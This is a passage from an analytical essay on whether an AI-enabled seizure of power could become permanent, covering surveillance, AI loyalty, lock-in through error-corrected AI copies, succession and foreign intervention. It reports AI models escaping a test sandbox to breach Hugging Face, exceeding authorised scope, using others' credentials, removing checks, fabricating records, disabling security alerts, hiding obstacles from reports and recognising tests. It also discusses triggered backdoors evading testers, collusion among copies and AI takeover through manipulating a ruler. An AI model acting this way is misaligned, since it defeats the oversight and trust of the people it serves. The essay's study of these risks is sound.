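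This requirement is much easier to meet than finding every dissenter. An army needs factories, fuel and thousands of recruits, and a regime can find a factory by satellite without knowing what its owner thinks. If this is right, a regime could be secure from its own people without preventing opposition from forming.

But the lower requirement applies only to a ruler who no longer needs his subjects. One who still relies on human soldiers and workers has to worry about unarmed people, as Kapp discovered in 1920, and learn about a strike before it starts. He would therefore need the most surveillance in his early years, when he had the least automation to support it. As machines took over the work of his enforcers and workers, he would need to know less about what people were thinking.

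Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say they are most uncertain about cybersecurity. A regime that ran everything through connected machines might be vulnerable to a single attack on all of them. The attackers would need no factory and few recruits, and their preparations might look much like ordinary computer work. To find them, the regime would again have to search a very large number of people for a handful who were hiding carefully.

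## Would the regime stay the same from within?

Even a ruler who had caught every plotter among his subjects could lose control of his AI systems, die, or change his goals. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a regime run by AI could guard against all of this, but they had in mind an institution that already dominated the world. A usurper in his first decade would still have rivals abroad, and his AI systems would be newly built.

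### Obedience in situations nobody has tested

Someone who rules through AI systems with singular loyalty needs them to obey in situations that nobody can rehearse, such as a quarrel among his ministers or a forged order in his voice. Developers can't directly test whether the systems would. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, it isn't possible to put a model in every situation it might meet, so the company tests it in narrower settings and tries to work out how far the results carry over.

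In 2026 the most advanced systems repeatedly went beyond what people had authorised. During the summer, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment, got onto the internet and breached another company, Hugging Face. In September OpenAI decided not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or telling users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). It would continue tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when doing so could be unsafe (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

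GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off in which a system that pushes past obstacles is more useful but also more likely to push past a prohibition. A ruler would face the same trade-off with more at stake. He would want robots that kept going when a crowd blocked the road but stopped as soon as he told them to.

OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to the company's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how far a system does what people intend. But it more often left known obstacles out of its reports, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and so takes an unchanged score to mean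 that OpenAI is losing ground.

A dictator whose AI left obstacles out of its reports would have a familiar problem. The colonel who assured Mielke in 1989 that no uprising was coming also left out the bad news. Replacing officials with AI would eliminate the officials' fear of the ruler, but it would not by itself make the reports honest.

Test results are still some evidence of how models will behave in use. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is for, and found that those that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in use. The models also respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though the company had found the opposite more intuitive.

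OpenAI also uses AI agents to look for ways to make a model misbehave. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user. At OpenAI itself, a user told one agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security alerts and switched them off.

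In most of these cases the system was pursuing the task its user had set and went too far. A ruler could tolerate some of that, since police robots that arrested too many people would not threaten his hold on power, but a robot that switched off an alarm might. It is hard to say how often this happens. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Eighty would be very few among all the tasks these systems do, but a ruler has to worry about even one failure at the wrong time.

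Training a system to obey one man may be easier than training it to balance the wishes of users, a company and the law. But its makers would still have to decide what it should do when he was asleep, drunk, out of reach or being impersonated.

### When disobedience helps the public

The soldiers who stopped using force in Bucharest, and those who dawdled in Seoul, helped the public by disobeying. An AI system trained to refuse unlawful orders might do the same, if the ruler's engineers couldn't train the refusal out of it. The systems that failed in 2026, however, ignored prohibitions to finish their tasks, not to defend the law. Such systems would presumably ignore a constitution for the same reason.

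AI that disobeyed a usurper could also leave the public no better off. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that if developers fail to make AI follow human intentions but keep building more capable systems, AI systems will probably end up ruling the world, with people permanently powerless. So if a usurper could not keep his AI loyal, his rule might not last, but elections would not necessarily follow.

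Suppose, with invented figures, that a ruler's machines have a 30% chance of escaping his control during his lifetime, and that a third of such failures would leave people free to choose a new government. The machines' disobedience would then have a 10% chance of restoring self-government and a 20% chance of giving the country a different master.

An AI system might not need an army to take over a dictatorship. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators* that dictatorships are far more vulnerable to algorithmic takeover than democracies. An AI system that learned to manipulate an American president could still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies. A dictator has removed such opposition, so a system that could manipulate him would already control most of the state. He might not notice,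 because the system would only have to keep giving him advice that he followed.

Elsewhere, Harari has said that such a takeover is far more likely than a robot rebellion, and that the only thing missing is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top. Past dictators have rarely trusted anybody that much, but a usurper who replaced his officers and officials with AI would already have done so. Harari's case rests on reasoning, since no AI system has taken over a dictatorship or a democracy. It also assumes that the obstacles in a democracy are independent of one another. If legislators, judges and journalists all relied on one company's AI, as in Hadshar's scenario about Apex, a democracy would lose much of its advantage.

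### A rival who steals the machines

A human rival might also take control. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The ruler's staff could use similar AI to find the flaws first, but an attacker would need only one serious flaw that they had missed.

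The ruler could buy his machines from several makers so that a thief would get only some of them. But he would then have several armies, each with its own engineers, and any of those teams might consider taking power itself.

A dictator would also need someone to check the machines for secret loyalties. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models, and one of them, Apollo Research, will look for signs that the models covertly work against their developers' intentions. ITPro reports that the assessors can see source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it. The dictator's examiners would need similar access, and they would learn a great deal about how to take control of his army.

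Whoever stole the machines would probably keep them. If a minister did it, the theft would count as a removal by insiders in Svolik's table. But people would only have exchanged one dictator for another, as the Greeks did when Ioannidis overthrew Papadopoulos in 1973.

### When a dictator dies

Caplan believed that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. The history of both countries supports this view a good deal. Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and that month his successors announced an amnesty that released about a million prisoners from the camps. Mao died in September 1976. Within a month his successor had arrested Mao's closest radical allies, and by the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping was starting to open the economy. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985 after three elderly predecessors had died in 28 months.

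Some leaders changed course while still in power. In 1921, after the economy collapsed and the sailors at Kronstadt rebelled, Lenin gave up seizing the peasants' grain and let them trade. North Korea shows that a leader's death may change little, since neither Kim Jong Il nor Kim Jong Un loosened the regime much after succeeding his father.

Caplan also thought Soviet party members lost faith because people in freer countries were so obviously richer and happier. If he was right, a new leader made change possible, and the comparison with other countries was much of the reason for it. A regime with no freer neighbours could perhaps have changed leaders without changing course.

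Research on dictators' deaths seems at first to contradict him. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, in *When Dictators Die* (2016), examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014. The regime survived in roughly nine cases out of ten, and democracy hardly ever followed. A dictator who has lasted long enough to die in office has usually dealt with his rivals, and the people around him have jobs and fortunes to protect, so they tend to agree on a successor.

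Both findings can be true because they are about different things. China has had one regime since 1949 if the test is whether the Communist Party still chooses the leaders, but a farmer's life was very different under Deng than under Mao. Succession has often made government milder but has rarely led to self-government.

The finding also allows a rough estimate of how much succession adds to the annual risk of removal. If rulers reign for 25 years and one death in ten brings down the regime, it adds only about 0.4% a year. A regime could still have a better than even chance of lasting sixty years if its other risks were small.

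A ruler's death can change a regime even when he has prepared for it, as happened in Spain. Franco supervised the education of Juan Carlos, the grandson of Spain's last king, and named him as successor in 1969. Juan Carlos swore loyalty to the regime's principles. Franco died in November 1975, and nineteen months later Spain held free elections under a prime minister who had been an official in the regime.

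80,000 Hours suggests that better lie detection could help a regime keep out anyone who wasn't a true believer. Lie detection might have caught a prince who was already planning to dismantle the system, but it would be much less useful against an heir who meant his oath and changed his mind once he was in charge.

### Would ending old age help?

Sandberg estimates that eliminating ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, according to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. He hadn't published the full results when they wrote, but other figures make his estimate believable. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count 79 deaths in office and Svolik counts 316 forced removals, or about one death for every four removals. If every dictator faced the same steady risks, eliminating those deaths would lengthen the average reign of seven years by about a quarter, or less than two years.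 Sandberg's figure is probably higher because the dictators who die in office are mostly the secure ones, who would have stayed in power longest.

The average is a poor guide to a secure ruler, however. Consider two dictators aged fifty, each of whom would otherwise live to eighty.

| Annual risk of removal | Expected further rule, dying at 80 | Expected further rule without ageing |
|---|---|---|
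| 13% | 7.5 years | 7.7 years |
| 1% | 26 years | 100 years |

Ending aging would extend a dictator's rule by only about two months on average if he faced the removal risk of a typical military regime, because he would almost certainly be overthrown before he grew old. With a 1% annual risk, he would gain 74 years. AI that protected a ruler from his generals and his people would therefore make ending aging far more valuable to him than Sandberg's estimate suggests.

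No treatment of this kind existed in 2026, so a usurper would have to plan for his death. Loyal machines would make some of the old problems of succession worse. If he told them to obey his son from the moment he died, his son would have a reason to kill him. If he named nobody, the machines would have no one to obey after his death, and his ministers might fight over the right to command them.

### How AI could keep a regime's aims fixed

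Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how a regime could do without an heir. Its founders would entrust their aims to AI systems and design the institution so that those aims never changed.

Written instructions aren't enough, because their authors can't foresee every case. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that a new technology has created. An AI system could discuss difficult cases with the founders at length until it could judge new ones as they would. Alternatively, the founders might have their brains scanned and run as software, which would preserve their views in more detail. But people care about themselves, so copies of a human mind might each pursue their own happiness and come into conflict.

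The institution would then copy the stored mind and protect the copies with error correction. In the simplest method, computers keep several copies of each digit and go with the majority. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of corruption, three copies give the wrong answer about three times in a million, and seven copies about once in 30 billion. Computers can protect a calculation similarly by doing each step several times. Both methods work only if the errors are independent. One fire could destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would keep copies all over the world.

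Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider this part of the argument solid. They are equally confident that an institution that already dominated the world could prevent others from disrupting it. They are less certain about getting AI systems to share the institution's aims and keeping those aims from drifting.

The regime could drift even if its computers never made a mistake. An AI system that runs a country has to keep learning, and if its aims are not separate from the rest of its knowledge, as people's seem not to be, learning may change those aims. The concepts in its instructions may also shift. Suppose the founders told it to preserve the traditional family. After a century of new reproductive technology, it would have to decide what that meant, and two sincere answers could lead to very different laws.

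To limit this, the institution could bring back the original version of the AI system for important decisions. That version would have learned nothing since the founding, so it would need to be told the facts of the case. The institution could give many copies the facts in different orders and let them argue. Differences between their answers would show how much the result depended on how the facts were presented. The institution could also reset systems that did routine work to a well-tested state every day.

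Voting would deal with random drift. If each of nine copies independently had a 5% chance of having drifted, the chance that at least five had drifted would be about one in 30,000.

Some jobs, such as scientific research, require an AI system to learn for months. Copies of the system that had learned less would supervise it, approve its proposals and test whether it was still loyal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect the tests to work well when testers and subject are equally capable, since the testers would recognise any clue that might reveal the test to the subject.

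They acknowledge one exception, a system that behaves perfectly until somebody shows it the prime factors of an enormous number. The system could easily check the factors, but testers would find it practically impossible to work them out in advance. To guard against this, the institution could supervise a system closely whenever the system encountered something unprecedented. It could also read the system's internal calculations, if researchers learned how to interpret them well enough.

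If one argument kept changing the AI systems' minds, the institution could train simpler systems to recognise it and keep it away from the others. As a last resort, it could stop philosophical research, or even all technological progress. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate practically any internal drift it wanted to.

### What could still go wrong with the mechanism

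Votes among copies protect a regime only against errors that the copies don't share. If one argument has a 5% chance of persuading all nine copies, the chance that the majority drifts is 5%, compared with about one in 30,000 if each copy had an independent 5% chance of drifting. Presenting the facts differently to each copy would reduce this danger, but it wouldn't help against an argument that persuaded them however it was presented.

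Copies might also break the rules together. OpenAI tests whether its agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Digital Trends reports that in the Hugging Face attack, agents that had escaped from a cybersecurity test compromised outside accounts while trying to complete their assignment. Agents with the same assignment may have the same reason to break a rule, in which case a vote among them would not stop them. The comparison is loose, because Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's judges would start from a tested state and be supervised much more tightly, but the attack is still a reason not to assume that many copies will check one another.

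A regime that competes with other countries also has to keep improving its AI, and each new generation is a kind of successor that may not resemble the last. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), GPT-6.1 Astra could do harder tasks than its predecessor without human help, but it was more deceptive and did worse on alignment tests, so OpenAI held it back. A ruler could do the same, but only for as long as he could safely use older AI than his enemies used.

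Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's scheme avoids this difficulty because a dominant institution has no serious enemies. It could forbid rival AI systems, take years to study its own, and settle for AI at roughly the level of a capable person, or stop progress altogether. Someone who seized power in only one of several countries could do few of these things safely, so their reasons for expecting stable aims are much weaker in his case, at least until other countries no longer threaten him.

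### A ruler who changes his mind

This machinery would preserve whatever aims the founder gave it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose aims they couldn't change later. If a ruler kept the power to change them, the regime's aims could change whenever his did.

Rulers sometimes change course. Chiang Ching-kuo ran the secret police for his father, Taiwan's dictator Chiang Kai-shek, and became president in 1978. In 1986 he let an opposition party form without arresting its founders, and the next year he ended 38 years of martial law. He faced pressure from the opposition and from the United States, and an automated state might have spared him some of it. But he could have answered that pressure with force, as his father had done. Rulers can also change for the worse. Mao was 72 when he launched the Cultural Revolution, which did enormous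 damage to the party he led.

If aging were cured, a ruler would have longer to change his mind. If he had a 0.5% chance each year of deciding to give up power, the chance that he would do so within thirty years would be about 14%, and within two hundred years about 63%.

He might try to prevent this by ordering the machines to ignore him if he became more lenient. He would then have to trust them completely, with no way to correct a badly worded order, and a man ruthless enough to seize a country is unlikely to give up command of it. He could instead let AI advisers decide what he read and whom he met, so that nothing unsettled him, but that would be close to the takeover Harari describes.

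### A ruling group that splits

A group can outlive any of its members and depends less on one person's moods, but its members can turn on one another. Stalin's successors shared power for less than four months. Lavrenty Beria controlled the security police and their troops, and the others feared he would use them. Khrushchev won over senior army officers, who arrested Beria at a meeting in the Kremlin in June 1953. He was executed that December.

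The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed such purges in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). Suppose the members of a group have nearly equal power, any majority can eliminate the rest, and nobody can make a binding promise. Two people can't share power for long, because the slightly stronger one will get rid of the other. Three can, because if two of them eliminated the third, the weaker of the two would be next, so he won't agree to it. A group of five will shrink to three. Seven is the next stable number, since three people aren't a majority of seven and any group of four, five or six would go on to purge some of its own members.

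AI might make promises between usurpers enforceable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people who disagree could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise. Five usurpers, for example, might build an army that would not move against any of them unless all five agreed. If all five trusted the army, none of them would need to strike first, and the group could be far more stable than Stalin's heirs were.

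Somebody would have to build that army, though, and whoever supervised the work could give it a secret loyalty. The other members would want their own engineers to inspect it, but each inspection would be another chance to tamper with it. The members might also disagree later about what the bargain meant, and an AI system that settled such disputes would have more power than any of them.

If each member of the ruling group commanded separate machines, a quarrel could become a war between automated forces. People outside a ruling group have sometimes gained from splits within it, because a losing faction offers concessions to win allies. The Romanian army officers who turned against Ceaușescu benefited from the support of a crowd. Members of an automated regime would have less reason to make such offers unless they still needed soldiers and workers.

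## Could outside powers reverse a seizure?

A ruler whose machines never disobeyed him would still face other countries with their own armies, factories and AI, and nothing he did to his own soldiers and workers would weaken those countries. Foreign armies ended Hitler's rule even though he had closed nearly every correction channel inside Germany.

### Final for one country or for the world

A seizure of power is final for one country if neither its people nor anyone abroad can undo it, but other countries still govern themselves. It is final for the world if no independent society remains that could undo it or offer an alternative.

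Whether a seizure is irreversible in one country or everywhere may mean little to the people under the regime, but it matters a great deal to the argument for acting in advance. Suppose a general in a moderately powerful country took power with robot police and no neighbour could remove him. Other countries would still have working legislatures, courts and newspapers, so they could study how he did it and change their own laws, much as Congress did after Watergate. Only a seizure that spread, or that happened in a state able to dominate the rest, would deprive every country of that chance.

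### Removing a ruler by force

General Manuel Noriega controlled Panama through its army. In May 1989 he annulled a presidential election that his candidate had clearly lost. American sanctions had already failed to remove him, and a coup attempt by some of his officers failed that October. In December the United States invaded with more than 20,000 troops, many of them from its bases in the country. Guillermo Endara, whom voters had chosen in May, took the oath of office as the invasion began, and Noriega surrendered two weeks later. The fighting killed several hundred Panamanians. Panama then abolished its army and has held competitive elections ever since.

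American forces captured Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela on 3 January 2026 but left most of his regime in place. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president. Eleven months later, according to El Espectador's *La captura de Maduro abrió una nueva etapa*, much of the old apparatus remained, including the electoral council that had endorsed Maduro's disputed 2024 victory.

American pressure opened Venezuelan politics somewhat. The opposition leader María Corina Machado returned from abroad in October and could campaign freely. La diaria's *Delcy Rodríguez dijo que “habrá elecciones” en Venezuela* (2026) reports that she called the transition irreversible. But Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026) reports that there was still no election date in late November. Rodríguez had said it would be irresponsible to bring elections forward before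 rebuilding the country's material foundations.

A raid like this might do more damage to a regime whose machines obeyed one man, because his captors could force him to order the machines to stand down. He could tell them in advance to ignore anything he said in captivity, but naming someone else to command them would be as dangerous as naming an heir.

The United States and Israel made a much larger effort when they went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, partly to topple its leadership. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him, replaced its dead commanders and closed the Strait of Hormuz. Oil rose above $126 a barrel, which contributed to Republican losses in the American midterm elections, according to *Will The Iranian Regime Survive?*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review.

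*How is the Iranian regime still standing?* (Ali, 2026) attributes the regime's survival partly to security forces that stayed united and partly to the lack of an opposition able to organise a transition. *War leaves Iran leadership intact amid split opposition* (Pakistan Today, 2026) reported that the opposition was still split in June, after months of war. Unlike Panama, Iran had neither an elected president ready to take over nor foreign troops in the streets to protect one.

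An automated regime might be easier to bring down with air strikes. Iran could hide missiles in tunnels, but a ruler who had replaced his army and officials with AI would depend on data centres, which are hard to hide and need enormous amounts of electricity. The institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe has copies all over the world, which would be impossible for a ruler confined to one country. He could still bury some of his computers or run smaller models on the robots themselves, so it is uncertain how much his dependence on data centres would help an attacker.

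### Sanctions, exile and example

Sanctions and war together have done Iran great harm. Inflation reached 89.8%, and forecasters expected the economy to shrink by 7.6% in 2026, but the country's rulers stayed in power. Sanctions put pressure on a ruler mainly by hurting people whose cooperation he needs, so they would have little effect on one who had automated everything. They could have more effect on a usurper who was still building his machines and needed foreign chips and parts. A usurper in Washington would be hard to punish with sanctions, because much of the world relies on American software and cloud computing.

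Foreign countries can also shelter a regime's opponents. Machado spent ten months abroad, and Edmundo González, the opposition's candidate in 2024, has lived in Spain since September of that year, according to Noticias RCN's *Delcy Rodríguez prometió elecciones limpias en Venezuela*. Exile keeps opponents out of prison, and they can return if the regime weakens, as Karamanlis did in Greece. But it requires a country willing to take them in and strong enough to refuse to hand them back.

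Free countries can weaken a dictatorship by being visibly better places to live. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan argues that this contrast did the most damage among senior Soviet officials, because they were the most likely to see the outside world for themselves. He thinks the effect is much weaker on dictatorships that don't try to control every part of life, since many of them provide reasonable prosperity. An automated economy could make a dictatorship very rich, and AI officials would not be tempted by a neighbour's standard of living.

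Rulers may also see a neighbour's success as a weakness to exploit. A *Foreign Affairs* essay, republished in Russian by Minval Politika, describes Iran's leaders as viewing the Gulf states' economic and technological achievements this way. It also argues that the war tied the regime more closely to its revolutionary ideology but did little to rally the public.

A regime can avoid unflattering comparisons by cutting off contact, as communist Albania did. Caplan thinks such a regime could last a few generations before it fell too far behind to defend itself. Japan's Tokugawa rulers shut out most foreigners from the 1630s. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* notes that Japan almost completely suppressed guns during its isolation and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The Tokugawa government fell within fifteen years. AI could make isolation less of a handicap, since a country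 whose machines did its research would need foreign ideas less.

### Nuclear weapons

Anyone who seized power in the United States or China would immediately control a nuclear arsenal, so other governments would be very unlikely to invade, however strongly they objected. Foreign invasion ended Nazi rule, but in the countries that matter most to the argument, nuclear weapons had almost ruled it out long before anyone worried about AI. The United States attacked Iran and Venezuela in 2026, neither of which had nuclear weapons, but it has not attacked North Korea since that country acquired them.

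Nuclear weapons don't protect a regime from its own people or officials. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it broke up in 1991.

Nuclear weapons would also protect other countries from the usurper. France has a far smaller army than the United States, but it could threaten to destroy American cities if a usurper there sent robots to invade. This threat is a serious obstacle to making a seizure in one country permanent for the whole world, and the usurper would have a strong reason to look for a way around it.

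Missile defence might protect a state from nuclear retaliation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a state with truly effective defences could strike first without fearing retaliation, and how a rival that saw such defences coming might attack before they were ready. The defences would have to be extremely reliable. If a rival launched 100 warheads and the defence had a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, it would stop all 100 only about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it would stop them all about 90% of the time, leaving about a one in ten chance of losing at least one city. AI might offer other ways to prevent retaliation, such as hacking launch systems or finding every submarine, but nobody yet knows how well they would work.

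A nuclear threat is also believable only when the stakes are very high. No government would start a nuclear war over a patent or a mining contract, so a usurper might come to dominate other countries without ever giving them a good enough reason to use their weapons.

### How a seizure could spread from the leading country

MacAskill and Moorhouse list ways a country could make a temporary technological lead permanent without conquest. It could buy up rare minerals and the best sites for generating power, build huge solar farms on the high seas, or use its influence to rewrite international rules in its favour. It could also be the first to build industry in space, where far more of the Sun's energy is available than on Earth. Other countries might get richer in the meantime but still end up unable to resist.

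A usurper could also threaten outside powers. 80,000 Hours suggests that a state with a large enough lead in AI might not need deadly force, because rivals could give in once they saw what it could do. Allies who had bought military AI from the usurper's country would have to worry that it was secretly loyal to him. He could help sympathetic politicians in other countries seize power with the same tools.

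All of this takes time, so much depends on how long his lead would last. In 2026 the leading companies were close together. That spring Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself, and let selected companies use it to repair their systems first. By September OpenAI had reported a similar ability in GPT-6 Astra.

Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, have also tended to follow the best closed models within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that roughly matched a reasoning model OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Open-weight models still trailed the best closed ones in 2026, but the gap was probably much shorter than the decade or so that a usurper might need to automate a country.

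The close match between the American companies would do little to help France or Japan, however, because a usurper in Washington would control all of them. Other countries would have to rely on the best AI outside his reach, which in 2026 mostly meant Chinese models. Many of these were open-weight, so a government that had already downloaded one could keep using it whatever he did. That government would still need enough chips to run the model, and American companies design most of the best chips. He could also decide which countries got early access to new American models to repair their defences.

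### Could a short lead be enough?

Automated AI research could make a lead of a few months much more valuable. If AI made progress ten times faster, a country's six-month lead would equal a five-year lead at the old speed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a simple model of two economies on the same growth path, one of which started earlier. If both grow at a constant rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. If the growth rate keeps rising, the ratio increases. In their example, the leader goes from about 20 times its rival's size to about 150 times in one unit of time.

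The rival in this example is never more than one unit of time behind. If the unit is six months, the rival will have in six months everything the leader has now, so the leader has to use its advantage quickly or stop the rival from following. A usurper might stop the rival by sabotaging its data centres or cutting off its supply of chips. But he would be attempting this just after seizing his own country, while he still needed human soldiers and workers. Factories take longer to build than software does to write, and if he rushed untested AI into his army, he could lose control of the army.

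The short leads of 2026 are therefore good evidence that a usurper that year couldn't have dominated the world, but much weaker evidence about a period when AI does most of the research, because no country has been through one.

### Would other governments resist?

Outside pressure on a regime could also disappear without any country pulling far ahead. Caplan borrows one possibility from George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which three totalitarian states share the world. Officials in each would have no freer country to compare with their own, and each state would only have to keep pace with two others that were also stagnating. Caplan thinks the greater danger to such a system would be a region that broke away and became free. The world was far from this in 2024, when Stephen Clare wrote his profile for 80,000 Hours. He cited V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, which counted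 91 democracies, just over half the countries it covers. But if the United States became a dictatorship, the remaining democracies would be much weaker as a group, even though the count would fall by only one.

Governments might also create a world authority for good reasons, such as preventing an AI arms race. Clare acknowledges that controlling dangerous technologies may require international institutions with strong enforcement powers, and that a totalitarian group could capture them. If one did, no foreign government would be left to remove it.

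Clare expects most countries to resist a totalitarian superpower because it would be bad for all of them. He suggests counting a large part of NATO countries' military spending, which totaled almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, as an effort to counter this danger. This expected resistance is one reason he thinks a bid for permanent rule would probably fail.

David Althaus, a researcher who worries about fanatical and malevolent rulers, questioned this in a reply to Clare. He noted that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War, and as Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela seemed to be doing when he wrote. He guessed that autocracies produce 20 to 25% of the world's output. If they never reformed, a simple extrapolation would give them a similar share of humanity's future. He thought free countries might leave autocracies alone if attacking them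 was hard, or if the free countries cared more about sovereignty and their own losses than about other people's suffering.

History gives some support to both men. Hitler and Stalin signed a pact in 1939, but Hitler invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later. China's army saved North Korea in 1950, but neither China nor Russia stopped American forces from taking Maduro. Autocracies help one another, though not reliably, and a usurper who tried to conquer the world would probably frighten some of them into joining his enemies.

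However, Clare and Althaus are partly discussing different dangers. Clare considers one state that tries to dominate the others, forcing them to fight or submit. Althaus also worries about oppressive regimes that control only part of the world and stay there. Other countries would have much less reason to act against a dictator with nuclear weapons and loyal machines who left them alone.

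## Do the premises together make a first success final?

A dictator whom other countries leave alone could still lose power to a general, a popular uprising or an heir with different goals. Whether his seizure of power would be final depends on all these risks combined, and on whether he survives the years before his machines are ready.

### Adding up the risks

Suppose that each year a new regime has a 3% chance of falling to insiders, 1% to an uprising, 0.5% to a failed succession and 0.5% to foreign force. These figures are invented, but their relative sizes loosely follow the historical record, in which insiders account for about two thirds of forced removals.

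| What the ruler achieves | Annual removal risk | Expected duration | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 20 years | under 1% |
| Closes the insider channel | 2% | 50 years | 14% |
| Cuts every risk by nine tenths | 0.5% | 200 years | 61% |
| Closes every channel except foreign force | 0.5% | 200 years | 61% |

Stopping insiders helps this ruler more than closing any other single channel, but his regime would still probably fall within a few decades. Closing all three internal channels makes him no safer than weakening all four channels by nine tenths. Once the internal channels are closed, spending the whole national budget on police robots would not make his regime last any longer, because the robots would not reduce the foreign risk.

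One open channel therefore limits how long a regime can expect to last. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its total risk would have to be about 0.07% a year, so foreign force alone would have to become seven times less likely. Strict permanence requires every channel to close completely, or the remaining risks to shrink fast enough that their total over all future years stays small.

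The mix of risks would vary by regime. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Caplan argues that Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, and notes that Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. He doubts that better surveillance would have made such regimes last longer, since jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep Soviet citizens afraid after Stalin. Removing the threat from insiders would do little to prolong regimes like these, while a cure for old age or an AI successor might add centuries.

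Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that a regime which had spent enough to survive a few decades could perhaps become many times more stable for little extra money. Much of the cost of stability is fixed, such as the cost of restructuring a government so that it can continuously vet its essential AI systems, though they allow that other costs might rise. Their suggestion is more plausible for the internal channels than for the foreign one, because a rival can respond to each improvement by building a larger army.

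Nobody knows what the annual risk would be, and this uncertainty makes a very long-lived regime more likely than the average risk would suggest. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI changes nothing and the risk stays at 5%, and a 10% chance that AI closes almost all the channels and leaves a risk of 0.01%. The average is about 4.5%, and a regime with that risk would have roughly a 1% chance of lasting a century. The real chance is more than 10%, because a regime with a 0.01% risk would almost certainly survive. The chance of such a long-lived regime therefore depends mostly on how likely AI is to close all the channels together.

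### The premises depend on one another

A first success is final only if five premises hold: the ruler needs no human enforcers or workers, surveillance stops opposition, the regime doesn't change from within, no outside power reverses the seizure, and all this happens soon enough. If the premises were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 3%.

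The premises aren't independent, because they all rely on AI that is capable, cheap and obedient. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds such AI, and that each premise has a 90% chance of being true if someone does and a 10% chance if nobody does. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is about 30%, compared with about 3% if they were independent.

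A single invention, such as automated force, can weaken several channels at once. Machines that obey only the ruler won't join a crowd or follow a rebel officer, and he can use them to force many strikers back to work. In the invented figures, automated force might cut the risk of an uprising from 1% to 0.1% and the insider risk from 3% to 0.5%, with the remaining insider risk coming mainly from the ruler's engineers. The total would fall from 5% to 1.6%, and the expected duration would triple to about 60 years.

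The ruler may be able to keep power even if not every premise is true. If machines did all the policing and essential work, for example, he could manage with weaker surveillance. The argument is therefore less fragile than its five steps make it look.

But relying on the same AI everywhere also creates a common weakness. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that when essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure, their failures may become correlated. They are discussing harm to society as a whole, but a dictator who ran his army, police, surveillance and power stations on one AI model would face the same problem. A fault could stop the soldiers, disable the cameras and cut the electricity on the same day, giving plotters, crowds and foreign armies an opportunity.

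Suppose the ruler can survive the failure of any one of these four systems but not of two in the same year. If the systems fail independently, each with a 1% chance a year, two or more will fail in the same year about once in 1,700 years. If all four run on one model with a 1% chance of failing each year, they will all fail together about once in 100 years. Buying four different models would reduce this danger, but he would then have more engineers to fear.

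Dependence between the premises makes extreme outcomes more likely. A ruler whose AI works well may close nearly every route to reversing the seizure, while one whose AI fails badly may lose power suddenly, though whoever takes over may not restore elections.

### The years when people could still undo it

The other premises could all be true of a finished automated regime and still not help a usurper who never finishes building one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't claim that a highly stable institution would be possible as soon as AI could match human workers, since developing the right kind of AI might take more time. The argument therefore needs a separate premise about timing, because a few thousand stubborn people might at first be able to undo a seizure that later becomes irreversible.

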